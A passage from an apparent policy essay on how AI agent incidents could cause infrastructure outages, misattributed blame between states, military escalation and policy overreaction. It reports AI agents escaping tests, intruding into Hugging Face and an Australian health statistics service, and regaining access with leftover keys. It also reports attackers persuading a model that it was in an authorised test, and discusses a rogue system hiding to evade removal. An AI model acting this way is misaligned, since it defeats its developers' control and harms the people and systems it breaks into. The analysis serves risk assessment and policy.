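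A backup protects against failures like the FAA's only if it does not share the weakness of the system it backs up. In September 2025 an outage stopped flights at Dallas's two main airports for about five hours. According to a letter from an American Airlines executive in CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop*, two cut fibre-optic cables had disabled both the main data route and its backup. The FAA said that L3Harris had failed to make sure the redundant systems worked properly. The Dallas control centre was supposed to be one of the independent nodes that make a network harder to destroy, but it was not independent in practice.

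### Amodei's warning about a botnet

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, thinks a later episode could cost far more than any of these outages. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he accepts that the attack on Hugging Face did minimal economic damage. But he fears that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents that is just as misaligned could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

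A botnet is a large group of hijacked devices under someone else's control. In March 2026, American, German and Canadian authorities moved against four botnets that had together infected more than three million devices, according to DoNews' *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026). Most of the devices were cameras, video recorders and Wi-Fi routers, whose owners didn't know they had been infected. The botnets' operators used them to flood websites with traffic and rented them out to other criminals. None of this took much intelligence. Mirai, a botnet that appeared in 2016, spread by trying a list of 64 common usernames and passwords.

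*Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reports that several security specialists thought the claim far-fetched. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify said that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive because it runs on so many different networks and technologies. She also asked what "take over" would mean in practice, which Amodei does not explain. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a training organisation, said that hijacked cameras cost a criminal almost nothing to run, whereas a swarm of AI agents needs a model and a lot of computing power. A company that sells access to its model can watch for abuse and cut it off. Users of freely downloadable models avoid this control but still have to pay for computers.

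Lee's argument is a good reason to doubt that a swarm could run unnoticed on millions of household gadgets. It is weaker against a swarm that steals what it needs, as the July agents did when they took over the Modal customer's application without paying for it. The argument also doesn't cover code that agents leave behind. NotPetya needed no model or instructions after its release. Agents could write something similar in a few hours of computing time, and shutting down the agents would not stop it.

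Others whom Sabin interviewed held views closer to Amodei's. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel said that swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage by compromising just a few widely used software providers. NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage support him on how the damage could spread and how large it could be.

At $200 billion, Amodei's figure is still much larger, equal to the damage from about 20 NotPetyas. He shows no calculation and gives no probability for the scenario, which he offers as a worry. But agents could cause that much damage without controlling anything like the entire internet if they hit several big suppliers at once and the repairs took weeks. His damage estimate is therefore easier to believe than the takeover he attaches it to. Both are claims about what a swarm could do, and both depend on models that did not exist when he wrote. The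 period he gave runs from March to September 2027.

Past losses are also a poor guide here because future disasters may not resemble those already on record, as Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) warn in *Dark Speculation*. They suggest that one team write detailed accounts of disasters that have never happened and that insurers then estimate the cost of each. American insurers already do this for terrorism. In one exercise, they estimate what they would have to pay out after an attack on a street corner in Atlanta, given the weight of the explosive, the quantity of radioactive caesium and the wind direction.

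Estimating the cost of Amodei's scenario would require the same analysis, starting with which services fail and for how long. Past deliberate attacks give some reason to expect a lower figure. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, finds that publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of the strategic effects people expected, though he thinks AI may change some of the reasons for this shortfall.

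### When the remedy does the damage

Some radios and radars were still working, and the FAA could have let flights continue with them. It ordered a ground stop because a collision would have been worse than halting departures. Much of the disruption that weekend therefore came from a sensible precaution rather than directly from the faulty network.

People who want to remove an AI system from infrastructure may face the same choice on a larger scale. The engineers at L3Harris needed to block only two sites because they had a good idea where the trouble was coming from. OpenAI could shut down its research models because they were on its own machines. If nobody knows which computers an AI system has reached, the people responsible must either leave some of those computers running or cut off far more than they need to. Closing a large data centre stops every customer's services as well as the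 AI system, and cutting a city's power to be sure of reaching one building would do even more harm.

The world economy produces about $300 billion worth of goods and services a day. If a global internet shutdown stopped a third of that, a share chosen only for illustration, the loss would be about $100 billion a day. It would reach Amodei's hundreds of billions within a few days and Carlsmith's $1 trillion in ten. Some of the lost production would only be postponed, but people who could not get insulin that week could not make up the missed doses later.

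In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper from the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examines three extreme measures against a rogue system that has spread around the world: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (the burst of energy from a nuclear explosion far above the ground), a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools. Vermeer chose measures that one government could in principle take alone and quickly, which means other countries might have no say in a decision that cut off their own hospitals and banks.

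The three would do different kinds of harm. A pulse strong enough to disable a data centre could also damage the surrounding power grid and the electronics of anyone nearby. An internet shutdown would leave the machines intact but cut the people coordinating the response off from each other, and copies of the system might still be there when the network came back. Specialised AI tools should do the least physical damage, but they would put a second powerful program onto networks that people had already lost control of.

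In Carlsmith's most extreme case, a technological "reset", people destroy all existing computers. This would remove the system for good, but it would also remove the computers that run factories, including the factories that make computers.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise on a crisis of this kind, in which participants played senior US national security officials. They first had to respond to a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. A week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it and were spreading through digital infrastructure worldwide. Many players thought that current capabilities were inadequate and that an effective response might be almost impossible.

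The players' pessimism is partly due to the scenario, in which the agents spread very far before anyone identified them. Their requests are more useful. They wanted secure communications, backup systems for critical infrastructure, a way to analyse an unfamiliar AI system quickly, and a plan for finding compromised machines and switching them off. With those in place, a government could disconnect a smaller part of the network, and the people who depended on that part would have alternatives.

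### From days to months

AI power-seeking caused none of these outages, and in each case engineers had the main services running again within hours or weeks. They nearly always had working equipment to restart, and no intruder was still in the systems undoing their repairs.

Physical damage takes much longer to repair. Hurricane Maria wrecked Puerto Rico's power grid in September 2017, and the last homes got their electricity back about eleven months later. Researchers at George Washington University estimated that the storm's combined effects caused 2,975 excess deaths in the first months after it hit. Software can also break machinery. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at a uranium plant in Iran. If an attack ruined many large transformers, replacing them could take years, because manufacturers build most of them to order and utilities have recently waited two years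 or more for delivery.

Repairs also take longer when the tools they require have failed. A dead power grid has to restart in stages from the few stations that can start without outside electricity, and their operators need to talk to each other throughout. If the telephone network's batteries run out first, each network needs the other to recover. A company faces a similar problem if it loses its backups along with its data. Maersk's ten-day recovery might have taken months without the surviving copy on a server in Ghana.

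Recovery also depends on how many places fail at once. After a storm, utilities borrow crews and spare parts from regions it missed. A fault in software that everyone uses may leave no unaffected region to borrow from, and even a simple repair takes a long time if a technician has to visit every machine.

An intruder that comes back is the condition most specific to AI. This happened inside OpenAI in July, when later agents regained access with keys that earlier ones had left behind. OpenAI could rebuild its systems from scratch because it could do without them for a while. A power company would have to rebuild while still supplying electricity, and would not know whether a machine it had just cleaned would still be clean the next day. It might leave undamaged parts of the grid disconnected for weeks.

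A system that is trying to gain power has some reason to avoid the most destructive of these outcomes, since it needs electricity and working computers. But it also has strong reason to hide and return, so a long outage might result more from efforts to remove it than from deliberate damage.

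## Intrusions, mistaken blame and war

Misattribution means blaming the wrong actor for what an AI system did, or blaming an AI system for what a state did. Engineers can often clean up a network before they know who broke into it, but a government has to decide whom to blame before it can retaliate, and it may not suspect an AI agent acting on its own. If it blames a rival state instead, a break-in that engineers have already stopped can become a dispute between two armed countries.

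For a contained episode to start a war this way, five things have to happen:

1. An agent enters a system in another country.
2. The victim detects the intrusion.
3. The victim blames a rival state.
4. It concludes that the rival intended an attack, or was preparing one.
5. It responds forcefully enough that the rival hits back.

NonZero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem*, a newsletter essay from late July, describes a similar chain of events. Someone outside any government uses an AI agent to black out part of the American power grid. Hawkish commentators blame China, a president orders a matching attack on Chinese grids, and the exchange escalates to missile strikes. The writer thinks this is unlikely within a year or two, but likely enough to justify a serious effort to prevent it. The attacker in his scenario is human, but investigators would have much the same trouble working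 out who was responsible if an AI agent acting on its own caused a blackout while looking for computing power.

### From a break-in to an accusation

Agents have already entered foreign government systems. In June, one of OpenAI's agents reached closed parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service. Military networks are harder to reach because armed forces keep the most sensitive ones off the internet, but the Stuxnet worm still reached isolated computers at an Iranian uranium plant, probably on a USB stick. An agent might also find a contractor's password in a public file, as the July agents found Hugging Face users' passwords. The surest way to stop this chain of events is to keep agents inside the developer's own network, which OpenAI repeatedly failed to do in 2026.

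An intrusion risks starting a war once the victim finds traces that it can't interpret. Hugging Face's investigators first asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack on their company, but safeguards that couldn't distinguish studying an attack from launching one blocked the requests. The company then turned to GLM 5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). American investigators who suspected China of breaking into a naval base might be reluctant to use a Chinese model. Governments could save time by arranging in advance for their investigators to use capable models without those safeguards.

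Investigators assign blame by comparing an intruder's tools, servers and habits with those of known groups. An AI agent may match none of them, or may match the wrong one because it uses common tools and other people's machines. Human intruders have caused this kind of confusion before. In February 1998, someone broke into US military computers while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq. Some connections ran through the United Arab Emirates, and officials feared that Iraq was responsible. The culprits were two teenagers in California and an 18-year-old in Israel who had coached them. Investigators traced the Californians within weeks, and the United States did not retaliate against Iraq in the meantime.

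An AI agent's developer usually has the best evidence, since it has records of what the agent did and often of its reasoning. Hugging Face learned who had attacked it only when OpenAI came forward. A developer can end a false accusation by quickly admitting responsibility, but only if it knows what its agents have done, and OpenAI took nine days to find out. If the agent runs on a freely downloadable model, there may be no company with records to check.

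Tracing an agent to its source does not establish whether anyone sent it. If an OpenAI agent got into a Chinese naval network, Chinese investigators could correctly trace it to an American company that works for the US military, but they might not believe that it had escaped from a test. Stella Biderman, who runs the AI research group EleutherAI, said of the attack on Hugging Face, "If this was a Chinese model, it would be considered an act of cyberwarfare" (*Washington Post*, quoted in NonZero).

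The excuse that an experiment went wrong is easier to believe than it was before July, because several companies have now admitted that their agents broke out of tests. That also makes it easier for a state that ordered an attack to use the excuse falsely, and its victim would have no quick way to check. If investigators later exposed the lie, the next government to offer the same explanation honestly would have trouble persuading anyone.

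The victim may also act before it has the facts. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current AI tools could make this worse by speeding up a crisis and flooding leaders with information. An incident from the spring of 2026 supports them. An analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force, according to a CNN investigation summarised in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026). The model was not seeking power, and a person had asked it for the report, but a single false document was enough to prompt preparations for a military operation.

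A denial can sometimes end the matter. In 2016 a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons, and Pakistan's defence minister reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan had them too. Israel's defence ministry exposed the story as fiction, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point. The ministry could do this because it knew Israel had made no such threat. A government asked about an escaped AI agent might have to check with every AI company in the country before it could answer.

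### Intrusions that look like preparation for a nuclear strike

*Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) defines inadvertent escalation as crossing a threshold that one side considers harmless but the other considers significant. It distinguishes this from accidental escalation, which covers mistakes and unauthorised acts, and from catalytic escalation, in which a third party sets two states against each other. An escaped agent's break-in would be accidental or catalytic, because no government chose it. The later steps could well be inadvertent. For example, a government might put its forces on alert as a precaution, and its rival might take the alert as preparation for war.

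In one of Johnson's examples, which is close to the case of an escaped agent, a third party disguised as someone else breaks into a state's nuclear command systems, and the victim assumes its adversary is about to strike. Johnson bases his analysis on work by the political scientist Barry Posen, who traced inadvertent escalation to three causes: states read each other's defensive measures as threats, they have poor information during a conflict, and their military doctrines favour attacking early. An unexplained intruder would worsen the first two, and a doctrine of striking early would leave less time to discover the mistake.

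James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explained in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) why command systems are so sensitive. Nuclear and conventional forces increasingly depend on the same satellites, radars and communication links, which he calls entanglement. For instance, the satellites that would warn the United States of a nuclear attack also help it defend against conventional missiles. If an enemy disabled one to win a conventional battle, American leaders might think the enemy was trying to hide a nuclear launch. They might also attack the enemy's nuclear forces immediately, before they lost the systems they needed to limit the damage of a nuclear war.

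Acton returned to the subject in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020), which describes three ways a state could wrongly conclude that someone was attacking its nuclear forces through its computers:

- It could mistake spying for sabotage, since both begin with the same kind of break-in.
- Malicious software could spread by accident from an ordinary military network to a nuclear one.
- During a confrontation between two states, one could blame the other for a third party's operation.

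A misaligned agent could cause any of these mistakes without knowing what the computers it broke into were for. If it broke into a satellite ground station to use its processors, the operators would see an intruder with control over their equipment and no visible motive. Even after removing it, they would not know whether it had left something behind.

In its 2018 review of nuclear policy, the United States said it might consider using nuclear weapons after a non-nuclear attack on its nuclear command or warning systems. The statement was meant to deter states, and it can't deter an AI agent that is unaware of it or doesn't know what system it has broken into.

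An AI episode is much more dangerous if it coincides with a crisis. A government that found an intruder in its warning network when tensions were low could take weeks to investigate, but if missiles appeared to be on the way, its leaders would have half an hour at most. Acton was mainly concerned with intrusions during a conventional war, when each side already expects the worst. The more often AI episodes happen, the more likely it is that one will coincide with a crisis.

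Independent sensors are an important safeguard against false warnings of attack. On 9 November 1979, American computers showed a massive Soviet missile attack because of data from a test scenario. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, saw no missiles, and dismissed the warning within minutes. This check fails if the sensors and the links that carry their data are compromised together.

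In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published proposals to reduce these risks. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that Sisson wants the United States and China to give only humans the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on each other's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Jiang wants explicit rules against AI attacking nuclear command systems on its own, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control".

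Armed forces could follow such rules, which would prevent some accidents with military AI. The rules would do less to stop an agent that escaped from a company's test, since its developers had never authorised it to attack anything. But they might still help afterwards, because if both governments had credibly kept AI away from each other's nuclear systems, each would have more reason to believe that an intrusion was an accident.

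### How often cyber operations lead to war

Past cyberattacks offer some reassurance that intrusions need not lead to war. The United States took nearly eight months to publicly blame Russia for NotPetya, and then imposed sanctions but did not use force. Iran did not go to war after Stuxnet damaged its centrifuges. American officials later blamed Iranian hackers for flooding US bank websites with traffic, a much milder attack than bombing.

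In *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider describe survey experiments in which members of the American public read about attacks on their country that differed in means but had the same effects. People were less willing to retaliate with force against a cyberattack, even when it did as much damage as a conventional or nuclear attack. Kreps and Schneider conclude that people treat cyberattacks as a separate category, and that this distinction acts as a firebreak against escalation.

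That result is reassuring about AI intrusions, but the experiment tested the public rather than presidents and generals. It also concerned visible damage, whereas a leader who finds an intruder in a nuclear command system is worried about an attack that has not happened yet.

Erica and Shawn Lonergan go further in *Cyber Operations, Accommodative Signaling, and the De-Escalation of International Crises* (2022), arguing that cyber operations can help calm a crisis. The effects of such operations are usually limited and often reversible, and both sides can avoid discussing them in public, so a leader can respond to a provocation without starting a war. American behaviour in June 2019 fits this argument. After Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off air strikes and reportedly approved a cyberattack on Iranian military computers instead.

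Some of these reasons also apply to AI agents. A victim may still prefer a quiet response, and its leaders face little pressure to do more after an intrusion that breaks nothing. But the Lonergans describe governments that choose a limited operation because it is limited, and an agent may have no such purpose. A swarm of agents could enter hundreds of organisations at once without considering how the victims would interpret it. There is also no publicly known case in which a nuclear power found a destructive intruder in its nuclear command system during a war and blamed another nuclear power, so decades of restraint over stolen files and damaged computers are weak evidence of how one would respond.

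In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer describe a wargame in which 580 players formed teams that acted as a government's senior leaders in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. The researchers ran four versions of the game, varying whether a team had a cyber weapon that could disable the rival's nuclear command system and whether its own system had a weakness that the rival could exploit.

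Teams in the game that knew their own nuclear command was vulnerable did not rush to use their nuclear weapons before they could lose them. This is direct evidence against the most frightening version of the route to war, in which discovering an intruder leads to a panicked launch. The evidence is limited because nobody's family was in danger and the players knew the crisis would end when they went home.

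The researchers also found that teams with a cyber weapon were more willing to attack the rival's nuclear forces, apparently because they trusted the weapon to work. Teams with a vulnerable command system tended to give lower-ranking officers advance authority to launch, or to automate part of the process, so that the rival could not paralyse them.

The tendency to delegate or automate matters most for a contained episode. Suppose engineers find an AI agent in a nuclear command network, remove it, and correctly conclude that no state was involved. The military may still decide it can no longer rely on the network, and so let more people or machines order a launch. Even with the agent gone and no crisis under way, the chance of an accidental nuclear war is then higher than before and may stay higher for decades.

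### Blame in 2026

In July, while OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face, someone else used AI agents to attack Taiwan's government. According to Dream, an Israeli security company, the attacker took about four days to map 21 connected government systems, break into 85 accounts and copy more than 2,500 personnel records. The trade publication SC Media reports that Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed the attack. Many people suspected China, but Taiwan did not name a country.

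People directed this operation. Kevin Surace of the security company TokenCore called the attack near-autonomous, but he told SC Media that humans had chosen the targets and had reportedly persuaded the model that it was taking part in an authorised security test. This was misuse, whereas the agents at Hugging Face had chosen a target that nobody gave them.

The victims could not easily have seen that difference. Both intrusions lasted a few days, relied on weakly protected accounts and used agents that kept trying new approaches. The choice of data is a clue, since personnel records are more useful to spies than to an agent trying to pass a test. But in Taiwan, an exposed service had given the attackers names, departments and usernames, which they used to guess passwords. A misaligned agent that wanted more access would have reason to collect the same information. If OpenAI's agents had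 entered those systems in July, people would very likely have suspected China.

Taiwan's refusal to name a culprit is some evidence that governments can wait for proof. But Taiwan may also have held back because it has much to lose from a confrontation with China, and a stronger country might be less patient.

Australia treated the intrusion into its Medicare statistics service as a matter for inquiry rather than as a hostile act. This was an easy case because the responsible company was known and came from an allied country. OpenAI also reported no evidence that its model had accessed records tied to individual patients, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Canberra would probably have responded less calmly if a Chinese company's agent had entered the same service and the Chinese government had called it an accident.

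On 16 November, Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, suggested on Fox News that AI might be responsible for several of that month's American outages, although officials did not know the cause. He had first asked CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, which by his own account told him that the outages were "all individually unrelated" and that it saw no traffic suggesting a cyberattack. IBTimes UK's *Markwayne Mullin Cites 'Guy That's Very Smart With Tech' on AI Theory* (2026) reports that he then described a theory from an unnamed contact in the technology industry, who had briefed him about three hours before the interview. The contact suggested that programs able to write and repair code were changing things too quickly for older systems to cope.

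Mullin named no program and gave no evidence that one had caused any of the failures. The Federal Aviation Administration and Microsoft had already given other explanations for two of them. His claim did little harm, since he accused no country and said he was "98%" certain that the outages were not a cyberattack. Still, Mullin, the official responsible for protecting American infrastructure, heard his own specialists' assessment and, the same evening, gave a national audience an anonymous contact's theory instead. If the contact had blamed China, the government might have found the claim much harder to take back.

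The Mullin interview is relevant to a dispute between the NonZero essay's author and two critics. Shashank Joshi of *The Economist* replied to the essay that the United States was unlikely to wrongly blame China for a major attack, and that retaliation for cyberattacks has usually stayed limited. An unnamed AI policy specialist said that American officials would not jump to conclusions about a blackout. The essay's author answered that both critics assume a president who has competent intelligence staff and listens to them.

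Joshi's point about limited retaliation has better evidence, from NotPetya and other cases, but the author's point about advisers is also plausible given the Mullin interview. Both can be true, because a government can accuse the wrong country and still respond only with sanctions. The danger is a false accusation during a crisis in which leaders are already considering force.

### Strikes on AI projects

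A state might also attack a rival's AI project without mistaking an accident for an act of war. It could correctly conclude that a company had lost control of a powerful system, and not trust the company to regain control.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that states will threaten to do this. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. It defines superintelligence as AI that is much better than people at nearly every intellectual task. If one country seemed close to building it, rival countries would fear that the country might keep control of the AI and dominate them, or lose control and endanger everyone. Either fear would give them an incentive to stop the project.

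"Superintelligence Strategy" calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state could start by spying, then secretly sabotage a training run, then launch a cyberattack on a data centre's power or cooling, and finally bomb the building. The paper argues that the threat of sabotage already exists and that the great powers could make the standoff more stable. It recommends that states make the steps of escalation clear in advance, build large data centres away from cities, and share more information about their projects. It argues that no state will rush recklessly towards superintelligence if every state expects sabotage.

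Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND replied in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). They doubt the nuclear comparison holds. Under mutual assured destruction, each state refrains from attacking because it expects a devastating response. MAIM requires a state to attack first, based on what it thinks a rival is about to achieve. The attack may also fail, because developers can spread their computing over many sites, protect it or keep copies elsewhere. An attack on another great power's territory could start the kind of war the policy is meant to prevent.

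David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction, is more sympathetic to the goal. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), he argues that deterrence needs a clear line, a reliable way to see when someone is about to cross it, and enough time to act. States may have none of these as superintelligence approaches. He therefore wants them to draw the line earlier, at developments that are easier to observe and where a late response would be less dangerous.

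His argument applies especially to contained episodes. Suppose a state threatened to sabotage any project that lost control of its AI. California alleges at least 80 losses of control at OpenAI, and it would be absurd to treat each alleged loss as grounds for an attack. If the state responded only to the most serious cases, it would need details that outsiders don't have and that even OpenAI didn't have for several days during the July attack.

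A rival might learn of an episode late and strike after the developer had contained it. The strike would then only cause damage and give a reason for revenge. An earlier strike might make containment harder. For example, sabotage that cut power to a data centre could shut down the monitoring tools along with the agents, while any copies of the agents on other machines kept running.

States have attacked dangerous projects in other countries before. Israel bombed a nuclear reactor under construction in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and neither attack led to a wider war. But Iraq and Syria had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. An attack on a major AI project in the United States or China would hit a nuclear power, and it would probably have to succeed against several sites at once.

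Deliberate strikes would require more severe episodes than those of 2026. No government has publicly threatened to attack OpenAI over them, and the agents were far less capable than the systems Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have in mind. The risk would grow if AI systems became much more powerful while episodes remained common and developers took weeks to explain them. Faster, verifiable disclosure would help prevent strikes as well as misattribution, because a rival that can see a developer regaining control has less reason to intervene.

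### The US-China incident channel

On 25 September 2026, after a meeting between President Trump and President Xi in Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. They also agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The Chinese version refers to "AI incidents", while the American version refers to "SI incidents", where "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.

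Such a channel could be most useful after an intrusion, when the victim is deciding whom to blame and whether anyone intended it. An American official could tell Beijing that an agent in a Chinese network had escaped from a company's test, explain how to recognise it, and offer to help remove it. The message would be more convincing if it arrived before the Chinese had found the agent. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the purpose of the talks was to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems".

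Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need to make its major AI companies report serious incidents to it. The two governments would then have to agree which incidents deserved a warning, and they would probably need technical staff to handle them. He expects one likely trigger for a warning to be an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

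Chan's threshold might exclude an agent that entered a military network and broke nothing, although it could be more dangerous politically than one that closed a hospital. Triolo's would cover the military case but might also produce so many warnings about trivial intrusions that officials would learn to ignore them. A sensible rule would give extra weight to the type of system involved. Sisson suggests that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should go quickly to the leaders of both countries.

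Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the channel has no means of enforcement or verification. She compares it with the voluntary measures that Washington and Moscow used during the Cold War to make their behaviour easier for each other to understand. It would not slow the development of AI or change which country leads. Either side could stay silent about an embarrassing accident, or use the channel to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident.

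An older line between the two countries' armed forces shows that a hotline can achieve little if one side does not want to talk. Under a 2008 agreement, when one government requests a call between senior officials, the other has 48 hours or more to respond, according to Fortune (2023). Kristen Gunness, a RAND analyst, recalled an incident in March 2009 when the Americans called and the phone "just rang". Such a line might be tolerable in a dispute over a ship, but it would be useless to an officer with minutes to judge an intrusion into a warning system. In September the two governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

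The incident channel still seems to be largely unimplemented. According to EconoTimes, neither government had said publicly by 17 November who would staff it, which incidents would qualify or what should happen after an alert. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later and promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this agreement did not appear in any written statement from the meeting.

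As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the channel was working. Trump and Xi were due to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami. Until the channel opens, a company that discovers its agent in a Chinese government network has no dedicated way to warn Beijing. It would have to tell officials in Washington, who would then have to decide which Chinese counterparts to call, with no guarantee of an answer.

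## What past disasters show about overreaction and underreaction

A government that blames the right culprit for an AI episode can still respond badly. It might ban useful systems and leave the dangerous ones running, or shut down services that people need to survive. If governments usually make shocking events worse, even a small episode could be dangerous because of the response to it.

### What counts as an overreaction

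In *Policy overreaction* (2012), the political scientist Moshe Maor defines a policy overreaction as a policy that harms society without producing benefits that make up for the harm. The harm can be objective, such as deaths, or perceived, such as a public belief that a law is unjust. Maor also distinguishes governments that overreact to a threat they overestimate from those that overreact to one they estimate accurately. For example, after one attack, a cabinet might know that a second is unlikely and still close every airport.

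A response should be judged against the harm it prevents, not the harm the original event did. Suppose a faulty valve forces a plane to land early and nobody is hurt. Grounding every plane of that type costs far more than the incident did, but it's worth it if the valve would have made another plane crash. The difficulty is that nobody can directly observe how much harm a response prevents.

People react more strongly to an event that kills many at once than to one that kills as many gradually. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, Gigerenzer (2006) calls an unlikely event that kills many people suddenly a dread risk. He points out that preventable errors in American hospitals killed an estimated 44,000 to 98,000 people a year, yet few people avoided hospitals. He finds the common explanation that people fear what they can't control insufficient, because car passengers also have little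 control and usually aren't afraid.

Strong feelings also make people less sensitive to how likely a danger is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this "probability neglect" in a 2002 article of that name. He cites an experiment in which Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a risk. To avoid losing $20, people typically offered $1 if the chance was 1% and $18 if it was 99%. To avoid a painful electric shock, they typically offered $7 if the chance was 1% and $10 if it was 99%. A government whose voters think this way gets little credit for explaining that an attack is unlikely.

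Politicians have their own reasons to overreact. The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that they care more about avoiding blame than about earning credit, because voters notice losses more than gains. A minister may lose office for failing to prevent a second disaster, but seldom for ordering an expensive precaution. Maor's later article *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment* treats some overreactions as deliberate choices by leaders who want to please the public or look well informed. A workshop outline from IPPA, an association of policy researchers, adds that an institution's routines and myths can lead it to overreact without anyone choosing to.

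Laws written in haste are more likely to be badly drafted. In the spring of 1991, after dogs had badly injured several people in Britain, the government took about ten weeks to get the Dangerous Dogs Act through Parliament. The Act banned pit bull terriers and a few other types, although other dogs also bite and owners could argue for months about whether a particular animal was a pit bull. The rate of hospital admissions for dog bites in England more than doubled between 1998 and 2018. The increase doesn't prove the law made anyone less safe, but any benefit is hard to find.

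### Road deaths after September 2001

Gigerenzer suspected that many Americans who were afraid to fly after the attacks of 11 September 2001 drove instead, and that some of them died in crashes. Airline passenger mileage in October, November and December was 20%, 17% and 12% lower than a year earlier. Nobody recorded how many people drove instead of flying, so he looked at how fast road travel was growing. The table shows the change in miles driven from the same months a year earlier.

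| Period | All roads | Rural interstate highways |
|---|---|---|
| January to August 2001 | +0.9% | +1.0% |
| October to December 2001 | +2.8% | +5.2% |
| January to March 2002 | +3.1% | +3.7% |
| April to September 2002 | +2.9% | +2.2% |
| October 2002 to March 2003 | +0.5% | −0.2% |

He then counted fatal crashes. His baseline for each month was that month's average from 1996 to 2000, plus nine crashes because 2001 had begun slightly worse than usual. Over the year from October 2001, there were 1,505 more fatal crashes than this baseline. At 1.06 deaths per crash, that comes to about 1,595 deaths, which is six times the 256 passengers he counts on the four hijacked planes and about half of the roughly 3,000 people killed in the attacks.

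Fatal crashes returned to normal after a year, but some of the extra driving apparently continued, which weakens the link between it and the extra deaths. Gigerenzer reads the last row of the table as showing that driving also returned to normal, but that row compares mileage with months when it was already unusually high. If the extra driving had stopped, total mileage should have fallen by about 1%, but it rose by 0.5%.

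*Driving under the influence (of stress)* (2009), by Su, Tran and colleagues, tested Gigerenzer's earlier figures for the first three months after the September 11 attacks and found no significant national rise in driving or deaths. It did find a rise in deaths in the Northeast, near the attacks, and suggested that stress had made people drive worse. The test for extra driving was weak. It relied on nine monthly figures and would probably have missed a real increase as large as the one in the data. Deaths per head also rose by more than in previous years in 39 of 51 places (the states and Washington, D.C.).

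The location of the extra deaths is a bigger problem for Gigerenzer's explanation. *Roadway deaths up after 9/11 due largely to local driving* (University of Michigan, 2004) reports that Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan found 1,018 more road deaths than expected in the last three months of 2001. Local roads accounted for 45% of the increase. On rural interstates, where people who had given up flying would mostly have driven, deaths were only 1% higher than expected. Pedestrians and cyclists made up a disproportionate share of the extra deaths, and probably few of them were traveling to another city.

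*Driving fatalities after 9/11* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2009) controls for weather, road conditions and long-term trends, and attributes 327 deaths a month in late 2001, and as many as 2,300 in all, to travellers' response to the attacks. The monthly figure implies about 980 deaths over three months, which is close to Sivak and Flannagan's total but nearly three times what Gigerenzer's method gives for the same period. It is therefore fairly certain that deaths increased, but the size of the increase and the share due to abandoned flights remain uncertain.

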